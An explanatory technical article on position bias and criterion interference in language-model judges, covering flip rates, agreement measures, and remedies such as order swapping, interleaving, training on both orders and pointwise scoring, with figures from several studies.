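# Biases of language-model judges when weighing several evaluation criteria at once

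## What does a language model do when it judges responses on several criteria?

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text, most often answers that other models have written to a user's request. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as using such models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. It spread because human experts are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer to an open question good. Many judge prompts name several qualities at once, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Since 2023, researchers have reported that the verdicts can depend on factors that should be irrelevant, such as which response comes first in the prompt.

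The mechanics leave room for this. Gu and colleagues write a judgment as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material under evaluation and C is everything else in the prompt, including the instructions and the criteria. The sign ⊕ joins the two into one text, P is the model's probability distribution over what comes next, and E is the score or choice that a program extracts from the output. The model receives the responses and the criteria as a single string, and anything in that string, including the order of the responses, can shift the probabilities. The model writes its reply one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, so when it gives three verdicts in one reply, the first two can influence the third.

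The score also depends on how a program computes it from the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge scoring one answer puts 55% probability on a 4 and 45% on a 5, and for another answer puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 3. If the program takes the most likely score, the answers tie at 4. If it takes the mean, they get 4.45 and 3.9. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because whole-number scores often tie.

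### Where the verdicts go

Benchmarks are the most visible use. In *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, AI agents work through 91 office tasks and deliver spreadsheets, presentations and memos. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judges check each submission alone against pass/fail criteria. They also compare submissions two at a time, once on analytical quality and once on presentation, and may declare a tie. Three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) share the comparisons, with only one deciding each. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

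A judge can also pick the best of several responses before the user sees any of them. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a problem and entered them in a knockout tournament. Several judges vote on each match, with each judge considering one aspect, such as logical soundness. Every judge sees the two solutions in both orders and may declare no preference. Eight solutions require seven matches, so judging five aspects in both orders takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 judge calls per problem. Compared with three other selection methods, the tournament gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task.

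In training, the judge's verdict serves as a reward. The model being trained writes several responses to a request, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to turn several criteria into one score. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion independently and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns a single score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common explicit formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the total of the positive weights. Negative weights penalise faults. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced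 a substantial spread in the model's scores.

### Two travel plans, judged five ways

Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon, and a language model judges two responses on accuracy, completeness and brevity. The short plan is 150 words long. Its opening times are all correct, but it leaves out meals and transport. The long plan is 700 words long. It covers meals and transport and adds alternatives for bad weather, but it schedules one museum visit on a day the museum is closed. A careful reader would rate the short plan higher on accuracy and brevity, and the long plan higher on completeness.

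Real criteria conflict like this in a minority of cases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on a different one.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the two plans together and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it receives one plan and gives it a score or a met/not-met verdict. Either format can use a joint call, where one request covers all the criteria, or separate calls, with one request per criterion.

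| Format | One request contains | One reply contains | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, joint call | both plans, three criteria | accuracy: short plan; completeness: long plan; brevity: short plan | 1 |
| Pairwise, separate calls | both plans, one criterion | accuracy: short plan | 3 |
| Pointwise, joint call | one plan, three criteria | short plan: 5, 3, 5 | 2 |
| Pointwise, separate calls | one plan, one criterion | short plan, accuracy: 5 | 6 |
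| Pairwise, overall verdict only | both plans, criteria as things to consider | short plan | 1 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the count in the pairwise rows.

Prompts in use often mix these. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a joint call in which the judge scores both responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, and then names a winner or a tie. *MATO* (2026) uses a plain separate call, which gives the judge one response, one criterion and a description of what each score means, and tells it to judge "based ONLY on the given criterion". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a prompt that mentions helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail but asks only for an overall verdict, so nobody can check how the model weighed the criteria.

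Pairwise prompts also differ in how they treat ties. Gu and colleagues list a two-option version that forces a choice, a three-option version that adds a tie, and a four-option version that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad".

### Four requirements for a sound judge

1. Swapping the responses changes nothing. If the short plan wins on accuracy when it comes first, it wins on accuracy when it comes second.
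2. Reordering the criteria changes nothing. The long plan gets the same completeness score whether completeness heads the list or ends it.
3. A verdict on one criterion does not depend on which others are present. Deleting brevity from the prompt leaves the accuracy verdict as it was.
4. The overall verdict follows from the verdicts on the criteria by a stated rule.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the independence of criteria into a formula. Write M(c, R)[r] for the verdict of judge M on criterion r, when the judge reads conversation c together with the set of criteria R. An ideal judge satisfies

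M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two sets R and R′ that both contain r. The same paper concedes a complication: judging related criteria together may sometimes bring up useful context. Someone checking the long plan for completeness might look closely at the museum entry and so discover the wrong day. A judge that breaks this requirement is certainly sensitive to its surroundings, but only a comparison with human verdicts can show whether it judges worse as a result. Order offers no such excuse. A list of criteria might hint at their importance by putting the weightiest first, but importance bears on the overall verdict and has nothing to do with how complete a plan is.

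Any rule can determine the overall verdict, as long as somebody states it beforehand. Suppose the judge scores the short plan 5, 3 and 5 on accuracy, completeness and brevity, and the long plan 4, 5 and 2. With equal weights, the short plan wins by 13 to 11. If completeness counts triple, the long plan wins by 21 to 19. Both outcomes are sound, but a judge working under equal weights would violate the requirement if it gave these scores and then named the long plan the winner.

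### The measures

The flip rate is the share of response pairs on which the judge prefers a different response when their order is swapped. If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and keeps its verdict on 70, switches from one response to the other on 12, and moves between a preference and a tie on 18, its flip rate is 12%. Some researchers also count changes to or from a tie, and would call the same judge inconsistent on 30% of pairs, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which changes it counts.

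A verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same, because language models often pick their words partly at random. A fair test therefore needs a baseline of repeated identical calls. In the interference study, each model's verdicts agreed at least 98% of the time across random seeds, so chance can explain little of the larger changes seen when the criteria changed.

There are two ways to measure agreement between two runs that judge several criteria. Agreement per criterion is the share of individual verdicts that match, and exact match is the share of items on which every verdict matches. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of plans on three criteria, first in a joint call and then in separate calls, and four of the 30 verdicts differ, each on a different pair. Agreement per criterion is 26/30, or 87%, while exact match is 6/10, or 60%. The gap widens with more criteria. When Qwen3-32B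 judged HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to ten criteria each in this test, joint and separate calls agreed on 88.7% of verdicts but matched exactly on only 36% of conversations. If disagreements were independent, ten criteria at that rate would give an exact match of 0.887¹⁰, or about 30%, so 36% is roughly what we would expect if the disagreements were scattered across many conversations.

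Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave each label at their usual rate but ignored the texts. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 90 of 100 plans as accurate, and their labels match on 84 plans. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had marked only 50 plans as accurate, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one.

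Macro-F1 is another way to account for uneven labels. It is based on the judge's precision and recall for each possible verdict (first response, second response, tie). Precision is the share of the judge's uses of a verdict that match the human verdict, and recall is the share of the human uses that the judge matches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the three verdicts. Suppose people call 60 of 100 pairs a tie, prefer the first response in 25 and prefer the second in 15. A judge that always answers "tie" is right on 60% of the pairs. Its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75 for ties and zero for the other two verdicts, so its macro-F1 is 0.25.

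Correlation with human scores, the usual measure for pointwise judges, runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether high human scores go with high judge scores. It ignores a constant offset. If people give four plans 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect though no scores match. Correlation can mislead more seriously when the scores come from different requests. Suppose people give two answers to an easy request 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 9 and 8. For two answers to a hard request, people give 2 and 3, and the judge gives 3 and 2. The correlation over all four answers is 0.95, but for each request the judge scores the worse answer higher.

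Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder form of this on 5,000 requests with four answers each. The judge's correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within a single request, and 67% of comparisons between two answers were tied. Choosing answers by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

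### Why consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always answers "tie" meets all four requirements but gives the user no information about the travel plans. Its flip rate is zero, its verdicts don't change with the order of the criteria or with which other criteria are present, and its overall tie follows from its ties on the individual criteria under any sensible rule.

A judge that always answers "tie" can still agree fairly well with human labels. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with a baseline that did this. Because annotators called 94.6% of safety comparisons a tie, the baseline reached 47.7% accuracy averaged over languages and criteria, higher than five of the twelve judges. Its macro-F1 was only 21.3 out of 100, lower than all twelve. This is a good reason to distrust plain accuracy wherever ties are common.

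Working judges can also be consistent without being correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test that reversed the meaning of the criterion but kept the conversation and response the same. A judge that reads the criterion should reverse its verdict, so a stable verdict in this test is a defect. Verdicts reversed in 16.8% of cases in a set built on responses from the model Gemma, and in 32.2% in a set built on responses from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but faults would have to be very common to explain numbers that low.

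A judge can write a persuasive explanation, or rationale, for a verdict that disagrees with the human label. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the rationales for such verdicts without the responses being judged. The readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human verdict from 2%.

Inconsistency still matters because it limits accuracy. When a judge picks a different response after the order is swapped, at most one of its two verdicts can be right. A judge that flips on 20% of pairs can therefore be at most 90% accurate, averaged over both orders. Removing the flips raises this limit but doesn't guarantee that the judge becomes more accurate.

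Researchers also measure accuracy against different references. Wang and colleagues computed accuracy on MT-Bench, a set of model conversations with several human opinions per pair, using only the 1,132 of 1,814 cases where the people were unanimous. In PRIMEAPE, one person labelled each pair and a reviewer checked the work, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Zhang and colleagues instead treated the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. Using models as the reference probably overstates judges' accuracy, because models tend to share mistakes. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE, for example, agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28).

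## Why does swapping two responses change the verdict, and what does judging both orders fix?

Two studies from 2023 showed that the order of two responses can decide a judge's overall verdict. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare chatbot answers to 80 questions in both orders. With ChatGPT as judge, the small open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% of questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The prompt had instructed both judges not to let the order affect them.

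Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They generated both answers to each question with GPT-3.5, so the two were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. All three mostly favoured the first answer. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, had favoured the second answer in the other study, so the direction of the bias can vary for the same model. Labels also affected the results, as renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%.

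In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever came first, and each time its rationale was that this answer was more detailed and covered more topics.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that training data or the left-to-right design of language models causes the verdict to change, but did not test either idea. A left-to-right model processes the first answer before seeing the second, and can use the first when processing the second, so it never treats the two in quite the same way. Researchers know more about when verdicts change. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a close rival. It was also consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, compared with 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities.

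### Fifteen judges in both orders

In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each judge compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers on the 80 questions of MT-Bench. It also compared the work of ten models with a human's on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Counting both orders, each judge gave 7,040 verdicts, for a total of about 106,000. The abstract reports over 150,000 evaluations for the whole study.

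One of the study's three measures, repetition stability, shows how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt does not change. The researchers sent a sample of prompts three times each and took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, so A, A, B scores 2/3. Most judges averaged above 0.85, and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B reached at least 0.95. Random variation therefore explains few of their flips.

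Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. The MT-Bench prompt allowed no ties, so the verdict flipped on all the remaining pairs. Consistency there ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so swapping the responses changed the verdict on 18% to 43% of pairs. On DevBench, where judges could declare ties, consistency ranged from 0.23 to 0.89, excluding one model that failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time.

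Preference fairness captures the direction of the bias. Let r be the number of inconsistent pairs on which the judge leaned towards the later response, and p the number on which it leaned towards the earlier one. The raw score is

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

and the researchers rescale it to run from −1 (every pair flips towards the first response) to 1 (every pair flips towards the second). The expression simplifies to r − p, so the final score is just (r − p)/n for n pairs. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench, which looks almost unbiased. With a flip rate of 18%, however, that score means it leaned towards the second response on about 10% of pairs and towards the first on about 8%. On DevBench its score was −0.13, a clear lean towards the first.

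Shi and colleagues also found that judges flip more often when the responses are closer in quality, but their measure of quality exaggerates this link. They estimated the gap in quality from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. They counted each flip as half a win, which pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes the gap look smaller. A model with a 90% win rate on that count can have flips on at most 20% of its pairs, while a judge that always flips puts every model at exactly 50%. The 2023 result for LLaMA-13B supports the link without this circularity, because people also rated that model far below GPT-3.5.

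Response length had little effect on consistency, but adding a third response lowered it substantially for weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 to 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.82 to 0.67.

### A simple model of a flip

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows why close pairs flip. Suppose a judge has a preference d for response A over response B, and a bias b towards whichever response comes first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Then

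- with A first, the log-odds of choosing A are d + b;
- with A second, they are d − b.

If d = 0.4 and b = 1.0, the log-odds with A first are 1.4, and the judge chooses A with probability 0.80. With A second, the log-odds are −0.6 and the probability is 0.35. The more likely verdict flips even though the judge's mild preference for A is the same in both orders. This happens whenever b is larger than d in absolute value, so a given bias flips only the close comparisons.

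Averaging the two log-odds recovers d = 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.58, which understates the preference for A. This average always favours the response the judge prefers, however large b is, but with b = 3 it drops to 0.52, so a strong bias makes a real preference hard to distinguish from no preference.

Counting a flip as a tie loses more information. If the judge always gives its more likely verdict in each order, the rule turns every preference weaker than the bias into a tie. With b = 1.0, a pair with d = 0.9, where an unbiased judge would choose A 71% of the time, gets the same result as a pair with no difference. If the judge draws its verdicts at random from these probabilities, with d = 0.4 both orders favour A 28% of the time, both favour B 13% of the time, and the other 59% become ties. Of the verdicts that aren't ties, 69% favour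 A. That share does not depend on b, because multiplying the odds from the two orders cancels the bias: e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d).

Any two probabilities fit this model, because d is the average of the two log-odds and b is half their difference. The assumption that could be wrong is that d measures the judge's assessment of the content. Suppose the judge of the two Lisbon plans detects the closed museum only when it has already read the short plan's correct opening times. Then one order yields a better-informed verdict, and averaging weakens it by mixing in the other. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are the same in both orders, such as a bias toward long answers.

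Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*. They collected twelve verdicts per order from three models on five datasets. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on model and dataset, at least one order produced the same verdict all twelve times. We would expect this if preference and bias push in the same direction in one order and in opposite directions when the responses are swapped. But the bias changed in size and even direction from pair to pair within a dataset, so we can't estimate one b for a judge and subtract it for every pair.

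### Combining the two verdicts

Wang and colleagues proposed having the judge score both responses in each order and picking the response with the higher average. If the short plan gets 9 against 7 when it comes first, and 7 against 8 when it comes second, it wins on average, 8 to 7.5, whereas the tie rule would record a draw.

They tested this on the 80 pairs of ChatGPT and Vicuna answers, using the majority vote of three of the authors as the reference. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, but most of the gain came from asking for the explanation before the scores and averaging several samples, rather than from swapping the order. Six samples in a single order reached 60.9%, and three in each order reached 62.5%, so swapping added 1.6 points for the same number of calls, or about one question in 80. For ChatGPT it added 3.1 points.

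Disagreement between the verdicts also helped identify the pairs GPT-4 was more likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of pairs with the most mixed verdicts to the human annotators, which raised GPT-4's accuracy to 73.8%. Because the annotators' majority was also the reference, those 16 pairs automatically counted as correct, and the rise corresponds to nine corrected errors. GPT-4 had therefore been wrong on 56% of these pairs, compared with 37.5% of all pairs.

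When swapping the responses changes the verdict, repeating the calls in both orders can also settle which one wins. In the example where the judge picks A with probability 0.80 in one order and 0.35 in the other, twelve verdicts in each order would give A about 14 of the 24 votes. Vardasbi and colleagues keep asking in both orders until one response leads, which took 81% fewer calls than always asking 24 times, with comparable accuracy. Repetition can't help when swapping the responses reverses the verdict every time.

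Zheng and colleagues introduced the tie rule, under which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties, including those the rule creates. With all votes counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

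They also suggested judging each pair only once, in a random order, which takes half as many judgments as judging both orders. Over many pairs, neither model gains from its position, so a leaderboard can still rank the models correctly. In the illustrative model, A would win 58% of such comparisons, where an unbiased judge would give it 60%. Individual verdicts remain as biased as before, which matters if each one selects an answer for a user or serves as a training reward.

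### Nine remedies compared

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026) provides the most direct test of the tie rule on newer judges. It evaluates nine strategies: a plain prompt, order swapping with the tie rule, a rubric of five criteria, step-by-step analysis, votes over repeated calls to one model, votes across model families, a reference answer, and two combinations of these. Five judges, in their spring 2025 versions, compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a set in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table gives agreement with the reference labels before and after swapping, and the share of ties on MT-Bench.

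| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench ties | LLMBar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.7% | 3% → 14% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 24% → 33% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 66.5% | 4% → 21% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 68.0% | 4% → 17% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 68.2% | 4% → 13% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

Judging both orders helped every judge a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. The labels explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges almost never did, so when a verdict changed with the order and was turned into a tie, it had a fair chance of matching a human tie. On LLMBar one response is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. A user who can send undecided pairs to a person might still prefer a tie to a guess.

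The table shows that position bias persists. Ties rose by 9 to 17 percentage points after swapping, and each additional tie is a pair on which the second order failed to confirm a preference from the first. Soumik concludes that the bias is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that figure comes from pairs of identical responses, which are a poor test. In 2023, judges that constantly changed their verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped still called identical answers a tie every time.

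Other remedies did more than swapping. Step-by-step analysis without swapping raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. Combining swapping, the rubric and step-by-step analysis in one prompt gave the best MT-Bench result, 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on LLMBar three judges scored lower with it than with the plain prompt. Swapping had little effect on the largest bias in the study, a preference for answers formatted with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. Four of the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 on that bias, and swapping changed the average by at most 0.06.

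Larger models and longer reasoning may reduce sensitivity to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters were generally the most affected, and that when models reasoned at length before answering, the position of information in the prompt hardly affected their performance. These tests used answer options and passages of text, and comparing two full responses could be harder. In the fifteen-judge study, the early reasoning model o1-mini was no more consistent on MT-Bench than GPT-4o.

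### Interleaving the two answers

Instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, changed what the judge reads. Their system, PORTIA, works as follows:

1. It cuts each answer into three parts of similar length, at the ends of sentences.
2. It interleaves them, so that the judge reads the opening of the short plan, the opening of the long plan, the middle of the short plan, and so on.
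3. It asks for a verdict with either answer leading, and accepts the verdict if the two agree.
4. If they disagree, it searches for the cuts that give matching parts the most words in common, and asks again in both orders.
5. If the verdicts still disagree, it returns none.

The researchers ran six judges on 11,520 comparisons. When they asked the judges directly which answer was better, GPT-4's consistency rose from 93.4% to 97.0%, GPT-3.5's from 78.1% to 88.6%, and Claude 2's from 28.3% to 83.3%. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt in step 4, since any new prompt gives the judge another chance to reach the same verdict in both orders.

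Five experts then judged 80 pairs, and their majority verdict served as the reference. GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts rose from 55% to 63.75%, and GPT-4's from 60% to 65%. Claude 2's rose from 6.25% to 47.5%, presumably because most of its original verdicts were inconsistent and so could not match the experts'. ChatGLM2, a small open model, became much more consistent in the main test, but its agreement with the experts rose by only one pair out of 80.

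Coding questions made up the largest share of PORTIA's failures, at 17%, probably because the parts of a program depend closely on one another. Interleaving might cause similar problems for criteria that apply to a whole response, such as organisation, but Li and colleagues did not test criteria separately.

### Training a judge on both orders

Judging both orders doubles the computation and leaves the judge itself as biased as before. *JudgeLM* (2023) raised this objection and used the swap in training instead. It fine-tuned a judge on GPT-4's verdicts and added copies of the training examples with the answers and their scores swapped.

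In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such data achieves. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama models as judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each with a known better answer. One version was trained on each pair in a single random order. Another was trained on both orders and rewarded for each correct verdict. A third was rewarded only if its verdicts were correct in both orders. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions. In the last row, the judge scores each answer alone, and the first column gives ties instead of flips.

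| Judge | Flips or ties | Correct in both orders | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Trained on one order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| Rewarded only if correct in both | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Trained to score each answer alone | 9.4% | 53.8% | 58.5% |

The last column averages accuracy over the two orders and, for the judge that scores answers alone, counts a tie as half right. Training the judge on both orders did not change its flip rate here. The stricter reward cut flips by eight points but left average accuracy about the same, with the judge's correct verdicts falling more often on the same pairs in both orders. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, both-order data reduced flips from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the stricter reward reduced them to 26.0%. A judge nearly nine times larger, trained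 on both orders, still flipped on about a fifth of pairs in each set.

### Scoring each response alone

Pointwise scoring removes position bias because the judge never sees two responses together. It may also protect against some other distractions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs from MT-Bench and recorded which response each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then had a model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. The pairwise verdicts already combined both orders, so position bias can't explain the difference.

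A low reversal rate could mean that the scores are too coarse to reflect a change. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with formatting instructions that a program can check. One response followed all the instructions, and the other broke one, two or three of them. When they made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially with one or two violations, while pointwise accuracy held steady. The separate scores still reflected real faults, at least on this criterion. When both responses followed every instruction, pointwise judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

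Separate scores also cannot produce cycles. In another of their tests, Llama-3-70B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter version failed in 10.8%. Judging both orders doesn't fix this, because each of the three verdicts can stay the same when the responses are swapped.

A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so it cannot compare details directly, and close pairs often end in ties. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of decided votes in both formats, but when ties were counted, agreement was 66% for pairwise comparison and 60% for separate scores. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their pointwise judge beats their pairwise judges, but they count both flips and ties as wrong. If each gets half credit instead, the small pointwise judge scores 58.5%, against 58.8% for the best small pairwise judge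 in the table, and the large pointwise judge scores 71.9%, against 72.6% for the large pairwise judge. The pointwise judge leaves fewer pairs undecided but is no better at telling which answer is correct.

In tests, averaging scores over several samples reduced ties and made the pointwise judges more accurate, but it required extra calls that pointwise scoring might otherwise have saved.

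## Do some criteria flip more than others, and does allowing ties help?

A judge of the two Lisbon plans might give steady verdicts on brevity, which is easy to see, and unsteady ones on completeness. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences between criteria in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four open-weight models summarise each of 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025, then asked four judges to compare the summaries of each article in pairs. With six pairs per article, each judge compared 1,200 pairs, each in both orders. The researchers used two prompt layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. They collected no human labels, so the study measures how stable the verdicts are and can't show whether they are right.

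### Controlling length

In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. A judge that favours length tends to pick the same summary in both orders, so this bias can make the judge look stable.

Zarei and colleagues therefore set a target length for each summary of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the difference from the target, and the model revised the draft until it was within 10% of the target. All but four of the 800 summaries met this limit. The average length difference between winning and losing summaries shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

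The control also makes the test harder than many real comparisons. Capable models summarising the same article at the same length produce summaries of similar quality, so the same judges would probably flip less on answers that differ more in quality.

### The summary next to the article

When the judges had to name an overall winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The layout also affected the direction of the bias. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was shown first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was shown second on 1%. With the article last, those figures were 7% and 26%.

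In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, though one of the seven was close to even. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. Prompt layout is therefore one reason the direction of a judge's bias can vary.

### A tie option on its own

If the judge may also declare a tie, each pair has four possible outcomes:

- a consistent winner, when the judge prefers the same summary in both orders;
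- a flip, when it prefers a different summary after the swap;
- a one-sided tie, when it declares a tie in exactly one order;
- a stable tie, when it declares a tie in both.

Total order disagreement is the number of flips plus one-sided ties, divided by the number of pairs with valid verdicts in both orders. Stable ties count as agreement. Under forced choice, total order disagreement equals the flip rate.

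Adding a tie option to the overall question raised total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but the judge called a tie in only one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

Under the earlier model of a flip, a tie option can create disagreement between the two orders. Suppose the judge's preference d for summary A is 0.6 and its position bias b is 0.5. Its net preference for A is 1.1 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so A wins both times under forced choice. If the judge calls any net preference below 0.3 a tie, A wins in one order and ties in the other.

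This example doesn't explain the change in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the article first, its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the prompt allowed ties, even though it almost never declared one. The new wording changed its choices between the two summaries.

Small differences between prompts mean little here. When the tie option was added, judges picked a different winner in 10% to 24% of the cases where they picked a winner under both overall prompts. The two reasoning judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11% to 15% of such verdicts even between identical calls. The flip rates were steadier, varying by at most 5.7 percentage points over three repeats on 50 articles.

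### Four criteria and a written analysis

Zarei and colleagues next asked the judge for a verdict on each of four criteria: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. They took the method from *EigenBench* (2025), which ranks models by how well their responses fit a written list of values. The judge gave all four verdicts in one call, so the verdicts may not be independent.

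The researchers tested two remedies, separately and together. The first was the tie option. The second was a written analysis, which works as follows:

1. The judge reads the article and one summary, and writes a short paragraph on each criterion without giving a score.
2. It does the same for the other summary in a separate call.
3. The comparison prompt contains the article, both summaries and both analyses.
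4. The researchers swap the summaries and reuse the same two analyses.

The table gives total order disagreement in percent. The last four columns pool the verdicts on the four criteria.

| Judge and layout | Overall, forced choice | Overall, ties | Criteria, forced choice | Criteria, ties | Criteria, analysis | Criteria, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 37.7 | 73.8 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 |
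| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 42.8 | 82.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 57.2 | 49.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
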